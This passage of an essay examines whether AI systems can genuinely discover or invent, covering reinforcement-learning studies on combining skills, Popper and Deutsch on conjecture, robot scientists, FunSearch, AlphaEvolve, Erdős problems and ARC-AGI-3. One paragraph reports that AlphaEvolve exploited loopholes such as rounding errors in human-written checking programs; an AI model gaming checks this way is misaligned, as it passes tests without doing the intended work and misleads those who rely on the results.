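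Greater accuracy on single functions doesn't explain the improvement. The model rewarded on single functions got them right about 90 per cent of the time. If it had known how to combine them, it should have got three in a row right about 73 per cent of the time ($0.9^3$), assuming that intermediate strings were no harder than the original ones. It got almost none of these sequences right, so it lacked the ability to combine functions.

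A sceptic could reply that Llama could already combine functions, and that the rewards only removed a bad habit caused by the first stage of training. That stage used about 116,000 examples with one function each, and afterwards more than half of the model's answers to combinations of three ignored the combination. Yuan and colleagues found that training on strings also helped with Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent, but only if the model had already learned Countdown's basic operations. The improvement therefore wasn't specific to strings, but the sceptic could still be right, because the first stage could have caused the same habit in both tasks.

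Later studies have found that a model needs some experience of combining before rewards can help:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of calculations. If the model had seen examples with two parts, rewards taught it to handle three to five. Without any such examples, rewards brought no improvement, even though the model knew the individual steps. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.
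- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used combinations of four string functions. Rewards alone left accuracy below 3 per cent. A warm-up on worked combinations raised it to about 40 per cent, and rewards then raised it to about 50.

The difference may come from what the models had already been trained on. Llama had almost certainly been trained on a great deal of code with one function inside another before Yuan and colleagues began, so it may have needed only an incentive to apply what it had learned to the new functions.

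Training on combined problems also helps with ordinary maths. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-weight model trained on these pairs solved 69 per cent of chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

New combinations can also differ in structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented Countdown solutions as trees. For example, (8 − 2) × (5 + 1) splits evenly into two smaller calculations, while 8 − (2 × (5 + 1)) nests one calculation inside another on the right. Trained models could use tree shapes they had not seen in training. They learned evenly split shapes first and remained unreliable on those nested on the right, so difficulty depended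 on structure as well as length.

Reinforcement learning has done worse when a problem needs a different kind of strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate maths skills could seldom combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with combinations. It trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model's pass rate rose from near zero to 60–70 per cent on combinations absent from training, such as moving boxes with gravity, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as special repeating paths.

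### What separates the cases

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to reconcile these results by controlling all the training data. They trained small models, with 100 million weights each, from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. A problem counted as solved only if every step and the final answer were right, which excludes most lucky guesses.

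On problems with 2 to 10 operations, rewards improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' study. On longer problems, rewards raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The starting model could occasionally solve problems of that length, so there were some successes to reward. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well because successes were too rare.

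The starting model's earlier training also mattered. Zhang and colleagues set some of the problems in a different context, such as a school instead of a zoo. The model did not learn to solve harder problems in that context if its earlier training data contained no simple examples of it, or only 0.1 per cent, but it did with 1 per cent. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise concludes that reweighting complete solutions can't explain all the gains, and that much depends on which component skills the starting model has.

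This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of problem that the starting models could already solve in enough attempts, while Yuan and colleagues tested problems that their starting model almost never solved. Longer training has more mixed effects. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed 256 times before training. Some became solvable, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve more and more of the problems it could once solve.

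"More likely" and "new" also conflict less than they seem to in this dispute. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small errors multiply over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem on the first attempt about 36 per cent of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, although it has learned no new kind of step.

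### What would show that a skill is new

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K at 13 points during its training with rewards. Success on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They took the 256-attempt results as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The starting score of 94.5 per cent does show that the model could already solve most of the problems, but the increase is, if anything, evidence against their view.

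A convincing test would begin with problems that the starting model fails in thousands of attempts, with sensible prompts and sampling settings. Researchers would then have to give the starting model a second set of attempts, or they could mistake luck for learning. For example, a model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts. It then has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training.

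The trained model would have to solve new problems of the same kind, with valid steps, and keep its lead over the starting model as the number of attempts increased. For example, if the starting model failed 8,192 times on a problem, its chance of success per attempt would almost certainly be below 0.04 per cent. If the trained model solved it half the time, the chance would have grown more than a thousandfold, which would clearly extend the model's practical reach.

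To show that a model had learned to combine skills, and not only to carry out each step more reliably, researchers would also have to measure its accuracy on the separate steps. Its success on the whole problem should rise by more than the improvement on those steps would explain. Yuan and colleagues' experiment comes close to meeting this standard, but it still needs a check that the original Llama, before any training on single functions, could not already combine functions when given their code.

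Looking inside the model could also help. Bangera and Gupta trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's activations, and the classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 points in the training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features whose scores for involvement in reasoning began near zero and became clearly positive during training. The paper suggests that training built these reasoning behaviours from scratch, but a low initial score might just mean that the model used the features for something else. Removing these features from the trained model would show whether its new abilities depend on them, much as removing five frequencies showed what the addition network relied on.

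## Conjecture, invention and discovery by machines

In the experiments on reinforcement learning, people chose the problems and wrote the programs that marked the answers. A scientist often has neither a set problem nor a way to mark the answer, and followers of Karl Popper think programs fail in that situation. Popper thought that nobody does induction and that knowledge begins with conjecture, a guess that goes beyond anything in the data, which people then try to refute. His followers think programs can test and apply conjectures but can't make them.

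### Guesses with no method behind them

Miller, Popper's co-author on the disputed proof about probability, explains why experience can't supply a theory by itself. To learn from a success, an animal has to treat what it did as an action of some type. Suppose a rat presses a lever with its left paw just after a bell rings, and gets food. The regularity might concern levers, left paws or bells, and nothing in the event shows which. Miller accepts that animals may inherit an expectation of some regularity, but they still wouldn't know which one. He concludes that all knowledge eventually depends on blind conjecture. People use reason afterwards, to criticise their guesses and discard the bad ones.

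This is the need for an inductive bias again. But if the guesses are blind, a program can make them. The model of children learning about magnetism, for example, got its third category from a random change. Miller also writes that conjectures are "not generated by any cognizable procedure", which would exclude programs. But his argument shows only that no procedure can guarantee true theories, and some procedure could still produce them.

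Blind guessing is too slow, though, so the hard part is producing guesses worth testing. Miller would say that any rule for producing them is itself a guess. But the rules human scientists follow are guesses too, and scientists still make discoveries.

### Whether creativity comes in degrees

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, combines Popper's account with the theory of computation. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", he argued that the laws of physics allow *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a program that can think about anything a person can. He reasoned that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he also thought that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong post that quotes the essay, disputes this, citing probabilistic graphical models,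 which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, as an example of progress.

Deutsch therefore rejects the conclusion of the old argument. He thinks that some program can create new explanations, but that nobody knows how to write it.

His followers add that this ability is all or nothing. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, the 2017 forum essay that credits AlphaGo's knowledge to its programmers, says that an entity can create either any possible knowledge or none. It claims that dogs can't create knowledge, because evolution supplied their abilities and experience only tunes them. The essay argues mainly by analogy with computers. It says that universality is easy to achieve, which is why washing machines contain general-purpose chips, and that a device limited to some problems would be harder to build than one without limits.

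The analogy supports the opposite conclusion, because devices that can do some computations but not all are common. A pocket calculator is one, and a transformer that must answer in a single pass is probably another. Universality also doesn't guarantee much in practice, since Yang and Piantadosi's learner had a universal language and still failed to find some of the programs it could express. Humans might have crossed a sharp boundary, but the essay gives no good reason to think that nothing lies below it.

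Readers of the essay offered AlphaZero as a counterexample, because it was given only the rules of its games. A defender answered that its programmers still used knowledge about the domain, since they knew self-play would work for chess and not for poetry. They did, but knowing how somebody could learn chess is different from knowing the strategy they will learn. By the defender's standard, evolution would deserve the credit for general relativity, because it produced the brain that thought of it. The essay avoids this conclusion only by assuming that human creativity is universal and AlphaZero's isn't, so its claim about AlphaGo depends entirely on its claim that there are no degrees of creativity.

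### Robot scientists

Another reader brought up Adam and Eve, two robots that do experiments. Adam worked on yeast. Some of the chemical reactions in yeast need enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, and Adam looked for those genes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 survey by Ross King, who led the project, describes how it worked:

1. Adam stored what biologists knew about yeast, along with competing hypotheses, as statements in logic.
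2. It chose experiments whose results would best distinguish the hypotheses.
3. It ran them with laboratory robots.
4. It interpreted the measurements and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. Its successor, Eve, worked on drug discovery and relied more on statistical prediction. It tested some compounds, used the results to predict which others were promising, and tested those next.

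The essay's defender replied that anything able to generate and test hypotheses could also play the piano using a robot and run a nail salon. Adam could do neither, so either it did not really generate and test hypotheses, or the ability comes in degrees. The second is more plausible, because Adam discovered things about yeast that no one knew, including its programmers.

But Adam's hypotheses all had much the same form, that a certain gene is responsible for a certain enzyme. It could pick the wrong gene, but it had no way to reject the concept of a gene. King acknowledges this limit and says it is still an unresolved challenge for a machine to invent concepts its designers did not specify. He also points out that people usually give a predictive model its problem, its representation of inputs and outputs, and its measure of success. These are worth checking in any claim that a machine has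 discovered something.

BACON, a program from around 1980, shows how much the representation can matter. It looked for laws in tables of numbers, using a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rise together, try their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, try their product. If a result is constant, report it as a law. Given each planet's distance from the sun, $D$, and the time it takes to go round, $P$, it could proceed like this (with $D$ in multiples of the Earth's distance and $P$ in years):

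| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance $D$ and period $P$ rise together, so the program computes $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies those two and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant, as Kepler's third law of planetary motion states.

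In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins objects that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted Kepler's laws. It did not collect observations, separate them from errors, or decide that distance and period were the quantities to compare. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, including discoveries no human would have the endurance to make. But he thinks that frontier science requires a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems, and that a program outside such a community can't take part.

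Collins is right about BACON. His larger claim is harder to assess because it combines inventing a concept with getting other people to use it. Dechter's learner, without a community, introduced an unnamed predicate that turned out to mean "parent". Whether biologists or physicists adopt a program's new term is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on them.

### Explanations that nobody has listed

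In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that no one knows how to program *abduction*, the inference from a surprising fact to an explanation of it. A sympathetic review, Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, gives the example of documents that have vanished from a bank's safety deposit box. A corrupt official, a greedy relative or the local zookeeper may have taken them, or the owner may have moved them and then lost his memory. The list of possible explanations is endless, and new evidence that rules out some will suggest others. People see at once that the official is a more relevant suspect than the zookeeper, but according to the review, nobody has any idea how to program relevance.

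The review supports its point about endless alternatives with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which it takes to show that any consistent data has infinitely many explanations. The point is sound, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem is about the sizes of the mathematical structures in which a set of sentences can be true, and those structures aren't explanations.

Later programs, however, have undermined this conclusion. The review assumes that somebody must write a program's knowledge into it, and says that even the best Go programs need many explicit rules and heuristics. AlphaZero is a counterexample. Language models also rank the bank official above the zookeeper, although no programmer told them to. They learned from a vast amount of text what tends to explain what, so programs could learn to judge relevance before anyone knew how to write down what makes something relevant.

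Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a narrower claim in the position paper "LLMs can't jump". According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks language models can't invent a cause for which language has no template yet, but concedes that they can pick the most plausible explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease.

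Zahavy's example is general relativity. He thinks a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but not arrive at the assumptions. AI models typically learn by reducing the gap between their predictions and what they observe, and Newton's theory had almost no such gap. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a program that only reduced errors would also have attributed the shift to an undiscovered planet. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who would not feel any weight.

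Einstein had a contradiction between theories to work on, even though he wasn't responding mainly to bad predictions. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, nothing can travel faster than light. A program can look for contradictions between theories as well as mismatches with data, so the lack of anomalies isn't a barrier in principle. It is harder to judge which of many contradictions deserves ten years' work, and what to give up to remove it.

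### What would change Deutsch's mind

David Deutsch said in a 2025 podcast (Sana's *David Deutsch*) that language models are very useful and that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them. He expects them to go much further, but in a direction that is "almost the opposite" of AGI. He distinguishes creating knowledge from applying it. He considers adding 357 to 753 mindless because the goal is fixed in advance, whereas a gardener has no fixed idea of the garden and keeps conjecturing what it should be while working on it.

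*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post by one of his followers, contrasts inventing explanations that past data did not contain with remixing what exists. The two can be hard to separate, because a new proof may consist entirely of familiar steps, and "small or red, but not both" only recombines SMALL, RED, AND, OR and NOT.

Deutsch's account of how creativity evolved is also hard to reconcile with his view of language models. He thinks creativity evolved for copying rather than invention, because learning a complex skill from someone requires guessing what they are trying to do. For hundreds of thousands of years, on his account, people used it for little else. If a capacity for explanation first arose because it made imitation more efficient, training a program to imitate people might produce one too. This doesn't show that such training has produced one, but it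 makes "almost the opposite" a strange description.

When asked what sign of AGI he would look for, Deutsch said a book or paper, rather than anything in a machine. It would explain what general intelligence is, so that any program with the property it describes would be an AGI. He has seen no sign of such a work.

Deutsch gave a different answer to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at an event on 24 September 2025 described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* objects that success in one field wouldn't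 show mastery of others, but someone who thinks creativity is all or nothing doesn't need to check the others.

The two answers are compatible if the theory would let people build an AGI on purpose and the story might let them recognise one they had built without understanding it. But the second answer allows that people could build an AGI without understanding it, and this makes the question partly one for experiment.

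The story matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning them into actions (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*). This adds a second requirement, that a program have problems of its own. A doctoral student who solves a problem chosen by her supervisor has still made a conjecture. A program could likewise be good at explanations without having problems of its own, and most machine discoveries so far fit that description.

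### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) uses a language model to generate guesses. One problem it was applied to comes from the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. Mathematicians want to know the largest number of cards one can lay out without any three forming a set. For the real game, with 81 cards, the answer is 20. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest such collection known before FunSearch had 496.

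The researchers wrote a simple program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. They left out the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes a few of the best priority functions so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new function in the same style.
3. A checking program runs the function and counts the cards it keeps.
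4. Functions that work go into the store, and high scores make them more likely to appear in later prompts.

FunSearch divides its store into several separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over. Most of the model's suggestions are useless, but the checker discards them. FunSearch eventually found a collection of 512 cards that contains no set, which anyone can verify.

FunSearch returns a short program instead of a list of cards, so people can read how the answer works. In related problems, researchers noticed a symmetry in one of these programs and used it to narrow the next search, so the representation came partly from the program and partly from the researchers. The narrower search gave even better results.

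AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, applies the same cycle to longer programs and can change many parts of them at once. One of its problems was to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

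Both systems depend on a checking program written by people. Mathematicians including Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in these programs, for example by taking advantage of rounding errors. They had to write stricter checks to test for what they intended.

These systems vary guesses, criticize them and keep the ones that withstand criticism, which is roughly what Popper described. Their guesses are much better than blind ones because the language model has learned what useful code looks like. Every priority function was expressible in the programming language from the start, as DreamCoder's sorting program was. The systems changed which programs could be found in practice, and their programmers could not foresee the results.

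### Problems that mathematicians had left open

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand mathematical problems, and a website tracks which are still open. In October 2025, staff at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. It had done a useful literature search, finding papers that already solved the problems and that the site's owner had not known about.

In January 2026, AI systems solved Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and a system called Aristotle turned it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs. Erdős's wording allowed trivial answers, so people on the website had to work out what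 he must have meant. Lean could confirm that the proof was correct, but not that it answered the question Erdős intended.

That same month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that no number of solved Erdős problems would amount to true invention. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is "much harder" than solving one, and that current systems are nowhere near doing so.

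The claims have since become much larger. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The introduction to Collins's article notes that many mathematicians criticised the claim. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. Until mathematicians have read those others, they are evidence that the model can propose results, but not yet that it has discovered any.

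| Result | Who supplied the problem | Who supplied the representation | What tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON and Kepler's law | Researchers | Researchers chose distance and period, and BACON combined them | A check for constant values |
| Adam's yeast genes | Researchers | Researchers wrote the logical language | Experiments that Adam chose and ran |
| FunSearch's 512 cards | Mathematicians | Researchers wrote most of the program, and the model wrote the priority function | A program that counts cards |
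| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Mathematicians | Researchers set out the task, and the model rewrote the search program | Exact algebra |
| Erdős problem 728 | Erdős, with later clarification | Existing mathematics, with a line of proof from the model | Lean |

People supplied the problem in every case. The other columns vary more, and the middle one shows the program taking over more of the work. Solving and conjecturing are hard to separate because a long proof needs intermediate claims, which the prover has to guess before proving. A model that proves an open theorem has probably made many small conjectures, even though Erdős made the main one.

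A dispute over an enzyme system shows how hard it can be to assign credit outside mathematics. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A Copenhagen research group says that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

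If the group is right, people supplied the problem and at least some of the evidence, but it is unclear how much of the hypothesis they also supplied. Only a record of what Claude received, and when, could settle this. Neither side claims a new kind of representation, and "enzyme" and "gene" are old concepts. The hypothesis faces the usual test of whether experiments show that the enzymes do what it says.

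### Games without instructions

A defender of the 2017 essay wrote that AlphaGo's successor couldn't learn the rules of even one game, whereas people can learn the rules of all kinds of games. He thought it would be remarkable if a program could work out the rules of any game, a prediction we can now check.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to testing this. It consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, how things behave and what counts as winning. The games used for official scores are not public, so a model can't have memorised them. People can solve all of them.

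In its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation put the best AI score at 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, which the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
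| Provider Adapter, with features that OpenAI designed for managing context | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that passes a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of its history it can see. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The underlying model was the same, and the gap of 37 points came from code that people wrote. However, OpenAI's features contain no rules for any particular game, so they help the model with remembering and not with guessing.

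The rise in scores from less than 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that programs can form hypotheses about rules nobody told them. In this test the system also has to supply part of the problem, because it must guess the goal before it can pursue it. But people designed the games to be solvable by people, using a fairly small stock of ideas such as objects, keys and obstacles. Developers could also train models on the public games, which use the same ideas. A model could therefore get a perfect score without ever needing a concept that was missing from its training data. The foundation says it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

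### Stopping the clock in 1901

As a test of this, Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1901, four years before Einstein published special relativity, and asking it to come up with the theory (Diário de Notícias, *Hassabis, AGI realista e amanhãs que cantam*). Today's models have read about relativity, so their ability to explain it proves little. In *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (June 2026), Albergotti judged that current models would probably fail if they had only Einstein's evidence. Hassabis thinks they need a better grasp of the physical world, and calls imagination "a type of simulation". Zahavy similarly emphasizes Einstein's falling man. Neither has given a reason why a program couldn't run such simulations.

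The test is a good idea, but it would be difficult to run and to interpret. Digitized old books often include modern introductions and notes, and a single page of these could reveal the answer. There is also far less text from before 1901 than current models train on. A model that failed might just be bad at physics, so researchers would first have to check that it could solve ordinary problems of the period.

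A success would also need careful interpretation, because much of special relativity was already in print. By 1900, Hendrik Lorentz had proposed that moving objects contract and had introduced a "local time" for moving systems, and Joseph Larmor had published equations close to the ones relativity uses. Both still believed in the ether, the substance thought to carry light. A model that combined their equations would have done something useful, but it would not have taken Einstein's step of dropping the ether and treating local time as the time a moving clock shows. Judges who know the theory might read that step into a vague answer, so they should write down in advance what would count as taking it.

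They would also have to limit the number of attempts. One of a million speculative essays might well contain the idea that time depends on the observer, just as a model that guesses whole numbers will eventually hit the answer to a competition problem. The model would have to pick that essay as the best one without a checker that relies on knowledge of Einstein's 1905 theory.

The wording of the request matters as much as the cut-off date. Asking for a theory in which light has the same speed for every observer gives the model one of Einstein's two postulates. If the model is asked instead why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, it is given a problem that physicists already had in 1901. If it were asked only to find something wrong with the physics of the day, it would have to choose the problem too, as Deutsch requires.
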